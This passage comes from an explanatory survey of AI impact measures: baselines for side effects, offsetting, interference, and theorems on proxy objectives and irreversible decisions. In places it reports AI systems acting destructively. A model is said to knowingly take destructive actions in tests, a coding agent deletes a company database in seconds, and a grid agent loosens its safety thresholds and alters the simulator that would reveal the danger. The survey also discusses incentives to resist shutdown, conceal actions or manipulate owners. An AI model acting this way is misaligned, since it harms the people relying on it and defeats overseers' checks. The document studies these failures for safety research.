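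In 2024 Turner added that a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to smash vases to finish sooner if it understood that its owner wanted a clean room. It would be more likely to break one by mispredicting its own movements, and a penalty based on its predictions wouldn't prevent that. Turner still thought that AUP might one day help such agents recognise when an action is important enough to check with the user first. The vase-smashing robot may be more plausible than Turner supposed, because Claude Mythos 5 occasionally took actions it knew were destructive in Anthropic's tests.

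## What should the changed world be compared with?

A baseline is meant to separate what the agent does from what would have happened anyway. Two agents with the same deviation measure can make opposite mistakes if their designers chose different baselines. In the tests of attainable utility preservation, one baseline made the agent block a pallet on its way to a person, and another made it undo its own rescue of a vase. Designers have mostly used three baselines, and each fails in some situations.

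### The world as it was at the start

The starting-state baseline requires no predictions and works well when only the agent changes anything. If other people are also making changes, it gives the agent a reason to stop them.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of interference in a small grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Two equally short routes lead there. One passes through the dish's square and knocks the sushi off the belt, while the other leaves the sushi alone. Once the person has eaten, nobody can reach any state that contains the sushi. Because those states were reachable at the start, the agent incurs a penalty if it lets the person eat.

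With this baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. An agent with no penalty did better, scoring 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the sushi and usually didn't. The simpler unreachability penalty caused no interference, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the agent did, as in Box.

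### The world without the agent

The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent never acted. With this baseline, every measure came close to the best score in Sushi.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the penalty for that deviation is 2 points a step and the agent rescues the vase with 17 steps left. If it then stands still, it loses 34 points and keeps 16. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it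 loses only 6 points and keeps 44. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because undoing the rescue, known as offsetting, scores higher whenever an intact vase is penalized at all.

Whether the agent is penalized for rescuing the vase depends on the deviation measure. After the rescue, the agent could still put the vase back and let it break, so no state has become permanently unreachable. A measure that counts only permanent losses is therefore 0, and the agent has nothing to offset. A measure with discounting also counts delays, and the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away than in the baseline. Even that small loss is enough to make the agent destroy the vase.

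The table gives the results for the two combinations of world and baseline in which at least one measure failed. Every measure passed in Sushi with either inaction baseline, and in the vase world with the starting-state or stepwise baseline.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass |
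| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Fail | Fail |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Fail | Fail |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Fail | Sometimes passes |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Fail | Fail |

The starting-state baseline passed in the vase world because the vase was intact at the start, so the task and the baseline happened to agree.

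### The world without the latest action

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. After the agent rescues the vase, the next comparison starts with the vase already safe. Doing nothing would leave it whole, so putting it back on the belt now counts as a deviation. The agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for the same reason, and because it guarantees no penalty for inaction.

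In its basic form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase later hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Designers handle this with inaction rollouts, the same kind of simulation that detects an agent disabling its off switch. One rollout starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline state, and in both the agent does nothing from then on. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all later moments:

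$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing, and $V_x$ is whatever the deviation measure tracks, such as the reachability of a state with a whole vase. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent drops a vase that will land in two steps. $V_x$ is then 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards, so the average is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. The baseline average is 1, so the agent is penalized for a loss of 0.81 as soon as it lets go. If the vase takes twenty steps to land, the loss is $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, although the vase is just as broken in the end. If the agent instead made a single comparison five steps ahead, it would count the first fall in full and miss the second.

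Rollouts have their own problem, because the simulated agent can't finish what it started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground, so it never prepares to land, and the penalty includes a fall that the real agent would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would require the agent to predict its own later behaviour.

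### The door that ought to be closed

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent delayed damage from its own earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, because once the agent is outside, the baseline is a world in which the door stays open and the vase breaks. The inaction baseline instead uses a world where the agent never acted, so the door is shut and the vase is whole, and closing the door lowers the penalty.

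Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), described a more alarming case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps moving at a constant speed by default. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The impact measure penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, so running the light later adds no further penalty. Stopping might even add one, since it departs from the default.

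Krakovna traced both failures to a conflict between two aims. Designers want the agent to take responsibility for delayed effects, but they don't want it to undo its own good work. The stepwise baseline achieves the second aim by leaving out everything before the latest action, including any damage the agent has already set in motion.

So some offsetting is desirable. The agent should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the shop. It shouldn't put the vase back on the belt, because keeping the vase whole was the purpose of the task. Comparing the world with a baseline doesn't distinguish the two acts, because a baseline contains no information about purposes.

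Krakovna prefers to use the inaction baseline and let the task reward protect the result. Instead of getting 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, the agent would get a reward at every step while the vase is whole. If that reward exceeds the penalty for deviating from the baseline, the agent leaves the vase alone. This is reasonable, since a designer can be expected to know what the task is for, but Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the finished state regardless of the damage. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being switched off.

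If such a reward isn't feasible, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. In the vase world, the baseline restarts from the room with the rescued vase, so the agent has nothing to undo. On the trip to the shop, the reward comes only on arrival, so until then the baseline is a house with its door shut. But this works only if rewards are rare. If the designer gives the agent a point for each step towards the shop to help it learn, the baseline restarts as soon as the agent is outside, and the new baseline includes the open door.

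Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan with doing nothing for the same length of time. The agent would then close the door if it was due back within that time, but the penalty would not cover effects that appeared later. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting is often useful and seldom very harmful. Reversing a change made long ago, however, can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

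Lindner and colleagues propose using cause and effect instead. If the designer has a diagram of what causes what, the agent can leave alone anything that results from reaching the goal and undo the rest. The vase is unbroken because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent leaves it that way. Arriving at the shop doesn't cause the wind to knock over a vase, so that is an effect to undo. They leave tasks without a single goal state as an open problem.

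The rule also has a problem with tasks that do have one. Suppose the task is to light a fire in the grate, and smoke fills the room. The smoke results from the goal, so the rule would stop the agent from opening a window. The agent's owner wants the fire and the warmth but not the smoke, and a causal diagram can't distinguish the warmth from the smoke, since the fire causes both. Telling wanted from unwanted offsetting therefore seems to require knowing what people value as well as knowing the task.

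### Do people's reactions count as the agent's effects?

Using an inaction baseline requires predicting what people would have done, as well as what would have happened to objects. For example, a robot might push a vase aside to get past, and the owner might see the vase in its new place and decide to smash it, but would have left it alone if the robot hadn't moved it. Researchers disagree about whether the robot should be penalized for this. They call an agent "clingy" if it tries to prevent other people's effects on the world as well as its own.

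If the robot is penalised for the owner's reaction, it has a reason to prevent reactions. It might conceal what it has done or lock the room. If it isn't penalised, it can get people to do its damage for it, by threatening the owner or talking them into smashing the vase. One proposed rule simulates people as if they had seen the agent act, while the agent actually does nothing. The agent isn't penalised for whatever people still do in that simulation. This gives it less reason to prevent their reactions, but only on the assumption that it can't manipulate anybody. It is hard to see how a rule could separate a threat from an innocent remark without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

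A defender of penalising the agent for people's reactions could reply that preventing those reactions would itself be a very large change, so a strong penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid influencing people in the first place. This is plausible if the agent can only prevent reactions by locking people up. It is less convincing if the agent can do so by not telling them something.

The stepwise baseline with rollouts falls between the two positions. Before acting, the agent counts people's predicted reactions as part of the action's impact, so it prefers actions that disturb them less. Afterwards, those reactions are part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing them. A considerate person behaves similarly. However, the agent may still choose an action that itself prevents people from reacting, such as cancelling a meeting so late that nobody has time to object.

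### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

The baselines above began as practical fixes for bad behaviour. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive one from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. At each step, the agent therefore receives an extra reward for how well it could do an unknown future task from its current state $s$:

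$$\text{extra reward}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim F}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, $F(i)$ is its probability, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from $s$. The last factor is an average over all the tasks, which Krakovna and colleagues made equally likely. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if each step had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. The researchers set $\beta$ to the highest value that still let the agent finish its current task. A designer could do this without a hidden measure of people's true preferences.

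On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich. If the agent does nothing, the sandwich will be gone, and no future task that needs it will be possible. If the agent keeps it from the person, both kinds of task remain possible, those that need the sandwich and those that need it gone. In the simplest version, with only these two states, interfering pays whenever

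$$F(\text{sandwich}) > (1-\gamma)\, F(\text{no sandwich}).$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent takes the sandwich unless tasks that need it gone are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need it.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from a default course of action, the baseline policy, for any purpose other than the current task. To test for it, they set the task reward to zero, leaving only the extra reward, and check whether any policy earns more than the baseline policy. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

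The solution adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent receives its reward only when both have completed it. If the real agent needs $n$ steps, the reference agent needs $n'$, and actions have predictable results, the reward for that task is $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$. This can't exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, because the slower agent takes at least $n'$ steps. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it receives $\gamma^{n'}$. Summing over all future tasks and time steps proves that no policy can beat the baseline policy when the current task gives no reward. In the example, the reference agent lets the person eat the sandwich, so it can never complete a task that needs the sandwich, and the real agent gets no reward for saving it.

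The proof covers an agent with no task. An agent with a task will depart from the baseline policy to do it, and may then gain by steering the world back, including by restraining people who react to its work. The reference agent starts from the beginning of the episode, not the previous step. Krakovna and colleagues chose this so that the agent would close the door, and they accepted that the task reward would then have to prevent unwanted offsetting.

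In Sushi, the agent without a baseline policy interfered in every episode, and the agent with one never did. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. Another test was a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Each box stuck against a wall counts as a side effect. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task can't be reversed. With two boxes, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start caused two side effects, while the exact future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network version caused about one side effect, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

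Chance complicates the proof. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let this happen, but should not break the vase itself the rest of the time. If it compares the room with an average over all possible visits, the vase counts as 90 per cent intact even when the person is about to hit it, so the agent gains by stopping the person. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the room with one where chance events turn out the same way, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

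Lindner and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, because in a chaotic world any two specific histories soon differ completely. This handles chaos, but it can bring back interference if the agent compares an accident it can already foresee with probabilities fixed beforehand.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

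The proof works for any baseline policy, even a terrible one. Krakovna and colleagues write that choosing this policy is "outside the scope of this work". The usual choice is to do nothing, which is sometimes disastrous.

In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash. The stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee all over the seats, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. They suggest comparing the agent with one that keeps following the road, but that rule applies only to driving, and a general penalty was supposed to make such rules unnecessary. The older inaction baseline helps if the car was parked when the agent took over but, as Lindner and colleagues point out, not if the agent takes the wheel from a person while the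 car is moving.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, while Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't blamed for events it didn't cause. A safe baseline would deal with the spilled coffee, but it would also make the agent responsible for any accident that a careful agent would have prevented, which would give the agent a reason to intervene in other people's affairs. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as safe in each setting.

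Several proposals replace the no-op with a more sensible baseline. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent with that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Kosoy, who compares the agent with one that always hands the decision to a person. Kosoy proposed this to judge an agent's performance, but it could also serve as a baseline for impact.

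For agents that handle payments, databases and messages, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a contract to specify the default action in advance. The system sets the charge for a risky action by comparing it with that default, and the operator can't change the default after seeing the price. Otherwise, an operator whose agent was about to delete a database could lower the charge by choosing a default that was nearly as destructive.

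An agent might manipulate the comparison in a similar way. In the same discussion of Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise baseline is time-inconsistent, so an agent may accept a penalty to restrict its own later choices. Suppose an agent is penalised whenever it becomes better or worse placed to press a red button, and its route to a blue button passes close by. If it could first disable its ability to turn towards the red button for a while, it could walk past without further penalty. It would lose nothing it wanted, because it never intended to turn that way, and it would still do what the penalty was meant to discourage. Fixing the default action in a contract wouldn't prevent this, because the agent changes what it could do after the default action, not the action itself.

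## Must useful work use up something else of value?

With a good baseline, a designer can tell which losses an agent caused, but the agent may have had no way to avoid some of them. An engineer can spend an hour on only one job, and land planted with wheat can't also be woodland. An agent that improves one thing people value may have to reduce another, however carefully it works.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this kind of scarcity mathematically. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. The utility $U(s)$ measures how good the state is for people, and it rises when any attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Because resources are finite, only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ rises with every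 attribute. A state with $C(s) = 0$ is at the feasibility limit. A state below the limit has slack, which means that some attribute can rise without any other falling.

Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and on space on the page.

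The designers can't describe every attribute people care about, so they give the agent a proxy objective that includes only some of them. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers in the example include only revenue and engagement quality. The agent then moves the world through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

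### Why a fixed proxy objective eventually does harm

If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy objective leaves out is at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed space for more advertising and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

That need not be bad for people, since the gains could outweigh the losses. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under two conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed and incomplete proxy objective without limit eventually brings people's utility to or below any given level, however low.

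The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Formally, for every level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact. The second condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can be lowered far enough. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. By the second condition, the agent can lower the unmentioned attribute from that state and use the freed resources to score even higher. The states with the highest scores are therefore all worth less than $u$.

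The philosopher Neth gives a simple case in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Utility is $x + y$, the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy objective includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the agent ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If we extend the example by lowering the floor for beauty to −10, the agent gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and utility drops to −5.68. With a floor of −100, utility drops to about −96. The agent makes this exchange, which is terrible for people, because its objective doesn't include beauty.

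The theorem therefore depends heavily on the floors. With a floor of 0, an agent reduces utility from 6 to 4.25 if it starts with 3 units of each attribute, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy objective can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

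Neth's alternative condition, called Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some attribute the proxy objective leaves out is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Pursuing the proxy objective to the end then leaves people worse off than they started, though not necessarily by much. For example, suppose no attribute of the website can fall below 0. A page with no diversity is worth at most 17.32, so if the page is worth 18 now, pursuing any fixed proxy objective that leaves out diversity will eventually make it worse. Both results describe where the agent ends up, not how long the harm takes to appear.

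### What an agent can do with slack

The outlook is much better if the agent has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a proxy objective that scores the named attributes as people would, given the present values of the others. As long as those values don't change, the proxy score equals the true utility, so any increase in the score makes people better off.

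The following numbers are not in their paper but use their website, with a floor of 0 for each attribute. The attributes are, in order, revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being.

| What the agent does | Resulting state | Sum of squares | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 16 |
| Raises the first two and holds the others fixed | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 19.48 |
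| Maximises the first two alone | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.14 |
| Reaches the best possible state | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 20 |

The agent gains 3.48 without making anything worse if it holds diversity and well-being fixed. If it ignores them, it leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. It can gain the last 0.52 only by lowering both diversity and well-being from 6 to 5.

If the page instead starts at (2, 4, 4, 8), the squares already add up to 100, so no attribute can rise unless another falls. The agent can still hold the last two attributes fixed and even out the first two at 3.16 each, which raises utility from 18 to 18.32. But this lowers engagement quality from 4 to 3.16, which the rule allows because it protects only the attributes that the objective leaves out. So an agent can do useful work without any loss where there is slack, but not at the limit.

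Loss-free work also uses up the slack. At (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) the page is at the limit, so the next improvement will require giving something up. The agent could instead have used the same slack to raise diversity and well-being to 6.78 each. The work destroyed no existing value, since nobody had that extra diversity yet, but people can no longer get it without a sacrifice elsewhere.

Keeping the unmentioned attributes at their original values means using the starting state as the baseline. On a real website, users' well-being also rises and falls for other reasons, so the agent would have to interfere to prevent improvements as well as declines.

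The agent also has to hold fixed many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite impact penalties, including relative reachability, as early attempts to do this by limiting overall change to the world, and they expect doing it reliably to remain hard.

### How much slack does real work have?

Measuring slack requires knowing the best possible result, which people rarely do. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Stephen Polasky and colleagues estimated the slack in land use in 146 countries. For each country, they modelled the best feasible combinations of biodiversity, climate mitigation and income from crops, livestock and timber, and compared them with what the land provides now.

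Most countries were well short of the limit on what their land could provide. The Natural Capital Alliance's *How to improve biodiversity, climate, and economic development outcomes all at once* estimates that the 146 countries it models could together increase climate mitigation by over 20 per cent, or net economic value by over 80 per cent, without doing worse on the other objectives. The model includes the cost of changing how land is used.

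The room to do useful work without giving up something else of value varies a great deal. In UC Santa Barbara's *Better land use and management could improve biodiversity, climate and economic development*, Rafael Schmitt, one of the researchers, contrasted Japan with Haiti, which has used up a similar share of its natural assets. Japan gets nearly the maximum economic output from its land, while Haiti gets far less. An agent managing land in Haiti could therefore raise farm incomes a lot before it had to sacrifice any more nature, while one in Japan would soon have to choose between the two.

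However, some of this slack may exist only because the study left out rivers and lakes. Schmitt noted that more intensive farming might need irrigation and fertiliser, which would affect aquatic life and other water users. If so, some of the gains that seemed to involve no loss would harm them. Including another attribute in a study can never create new ways to improve the existing ones without loss, and it often removes some.

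The level of detail matters too. *Strategic land reallocation enhances carbon sequestration and biodiversity protection* (Gall, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) divided Great Britain into 814,004 squares, each 500 metres wide. It estimated how much each square would contribute to production, carbon storage and biodiversity as cropland, pasture, plantation forest or semi-natural habitat. It found that the country could produce 23.6 per cent more food and timber, worth £3.74 billion a year, with no fall in total carbon storage or biodiversity.

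They then compared 231 ways of weighting the three objectives. Eight produced plans at least as good as the present on all three, but these plans changed the use of 52.5 to 60 per cent of the land. Many of the changes common to all eight plans would turn semi-natural grassland into pasture. None of the national totals would get worse, but somebody who loves a particular heather moor could lose it. If every moor and meadow counted as a separate attribute, there would be hardly any slack.

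Gall and colleagues also estimated the best possible combinations of production and biodiversity. These form an almost straight line, so each further gain in one reduces the other by a roughly proportional amount. Moving activities to better places can increase one without reducing the other, but only until every activity is in the right place.

The same applies to time and equipment. If an assistant sorts a company's photo archive overnight on computers that would otherwise be idle, it uses little besides electricity. If those computers are busy with a hospital's test results, sorting the photos delays the results. The task alone therefore doesn't show whether doing it will displace other work. Well-run organisations try to leave few machines and people idle, so an agent may find less spare capacity in the most productive ones.

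The model also treats the limit as fixed, but a better seed or a faster program can make new combinations possible. Finding such an improvement is useful work, and an agent that did so would create slack as well as use it.

### Making improvements at the limit

When further gains require losses elsewhere, someone has to decide which losses are worth accepting. Whether it is right to give up one good thing for a better one is a separate moral question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask only how an agent could make trades that people prefer overall, even though its objective never includes everything they value at once.

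Their answer is to correct the objective regularly. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly how much utility people gain for each extra unit of scarce resources spent on it. On the website this is $1/(2s_i)$, so an attribute at 2 has a sensitivity of 0.25 and one at 6 has a sensitivity of 0.083. At each correction, the designer names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the agent shifts resources towards them. For a short distance, this is certain to make people better off.

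Suppose the agent that reached (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) no longer has to hold diversity and well-being fixed. It keeps raising the first two attributes equally and takes equally from the other two. Utility rises from 19.48 to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls towards 14.14 as the agent continues to pursue the same objective. The designer therefore has to stop or redirect the agent in time.

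The guarantee of steady improvement holds only if the agent moves slowly enough that it cannot leave the region where its current objective is reliable before the next correction. A company that reviewed its recommendation system every week could meet this requirement if the system changed gradually. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in about nine seconds, which left no time for a person to correct it.

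The agent also has to be efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only if this helps it raise a named one. Without this assumption, the worst possible agent could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. An efficient robot wouldn't break a vase for no reason, but it could still break one to save two steps, so the designer still has to choose the right attributes.

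If the agent is regularly corrected and also holds the unmentioned attributes fixed, it eventually reaches the best possible state. This time the designer names the most and the least sensitive attributes. The agent starts from (2, 4, 4, 8), which has a utility of 18. The designer first names revenue and well-being, and the agent evens them out at 5.83 each, which raises utility to 19.66. In the second round the designer names revenue and engagement quality, and utility rises to 19.83. In the third the designer names well-being and diversity, which brings all four attributes to 5 and utility to 20.

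In this method, the baseline moves at every correction. Well-being falls from 8 to 5.83 in the first round, so in the second the agent protects it only at 5.83. The overall result is the best available, but an attribute can lose value round after round even though the agent always protects whatever its current objective leaves out.

The method also requires a lot of knowledge. Neth points out that the designer has to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, although the difficulty of measuring them was the reason for using a proxy objective. Neth suggests a less ambitious rule of letting the agent work, stopping it when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better objective. This doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, but it only requires people to know whether things are getting better or worse.

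Even that can be hard to judge. Harm may appear late, and a natural disaster or someone else's actions may make things worse while the agent is helping. Neth's rule therefore needs an inaction baseline too.

### Naming everything but weighing it wrongly

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by naming every attribute people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value all the same attributes as people and always prefer more of each, but may trade them off at different rates than people do.

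One example is a restaurant run by an agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues proved exactly when an objective that names every attribute can still bring people's utility down to a level $\eta$ or below, assuming that the feasible states are bounded. Some such objective will do this, once the agent is powerful enough, if at least one state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls is worth $\eta$ or less to people. If all such states are worth more than $\eta$, no objective that names every attribute will do this.

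The website meets this condition for quite low values of $\eta$, because the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is at the limit and is worth only 10. The agent gets close to that state if the designer names all four attributes but gives revenue a thousand times the weight of each of the others. It then ends with revenue at almost 10, the others at 0.01 each and a utility of 10.03, which is lower than the 14.14 it reached when the designer left out two attributes.

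This result depends on the shape of the limit. If every state at the limit is fairly good, an agent can weigh things wrongly without doing much harm. The theorem also proves only that a bad objective exists. Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural objectives that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people's values. They don't estimate how often training would produce a bad one.

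They also consider objectives that are right about almost every state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. It agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A powerful enough agent chooses the crash. In larger worlds, a test that samples states at random could easily miss an error like this, but an agent searching for the highest score would find it.

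### Limiting how hard the agent tries

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much designers would have to tell a highly capable agent to make it safe. It studies objectives that score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

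They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. They set this threshold between the value to expect from an agent that pursues an arbitrary goal very well and the value $V_0$ of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. A robot with an untrained network, for example, will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. To stay above the threshold, a fully capable agent needs an objective containing at least this much information about what people want:

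$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, $v$ is slightly above the expected value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. If outcomes are hard to bring about, $p$ is tiny, and the designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes in case the first ones turn out impossible.

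If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it would be prohibitive for the coding agent, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the designer only has to supply enough information to identify an acceptable outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, that takes about seven bits. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to bring about.

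The proof also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Under the second assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value. They reach a similar conclusion if each cluster is still hard to bring about, but they leave more realistic kinds of learning to future work.

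They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The designer subtracts from the agent's proxy objective a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the proxy objective relative to the penalty. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the agent behaves almost as if it knew nothing, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it is as dangerous as an agent that maximises the proxy objective alone. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy objective and some value of $\lambda$ for which the agent does better on average than $V_0$.

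The best uninformed policies look equally good in advance. The main condition requires only some chance that one of them is really better than another, so that a small hint about which one to choose can help. The penalty resembles an impact penalty, but its baseline is a way of acting rather than a state of the world. Designers already use a similar penalty when they train a language model not to move too far from an earlier version of itself.

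Goldilocks' Law doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$, and the improvement over $V_0$ could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restricting an agent limits how much good it can do. They want to find out whether updating the objective while the agent works could avoid catastrophe while giving up less of that good. Because the guarantee covers only the average, an agent could satisfy it by doing slightly better than $V_0$ in most cases while destroying something irreplaceable in a few.

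## How should an agent act when a mistake cannot be repaired?

An agent that couldn't undo a decision may be able to postpone it until it knows more. Two economics papers from 1974 worked out the value of postponing such decisions: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry. Both concluded that people who expect to learn more should hold an irreversible step to a higher standard than a reversible one.

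Suppose the owner of a forest is deciding whether to build on it. Building is permanent and yields 10 in each of two periods. The standing forest yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it will be worth either 0 or 40 with equal probability, and the owner will find out which just before that period begins.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
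| Preserve the forest whatever happens | 0 | 0 or 40 | 20 |
| Build in the second period whatever happens | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the news, then choose | 0 | 10 or 40 | 25 |

Without the news, the owner can get at most 20 on average. Waiting for the news raises the average to 25, because the owner can then build if the forest turns out to be worthless and keep it if it is valuable. Economists call the extra 5 the quasi-option value. This owner cares only about the average, so the extra 5 does not come from a dislike of risk.

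Henry warned against replacing an uncertain value with its average. If building yields 12 per period, an owner who does this compares 24 for building with 20 for preserving and builds, even though waiting is worth 26. Building at once is the best plan only if it yields more than 13.33 per period.

An option can also be worth nothing. If the forest's later value were going to be either 0 or 8, the owner would build in either case, and waiting would only lose 10. An agent that kept every option open would often give up benefits to preserve choices that nobody would ever make.

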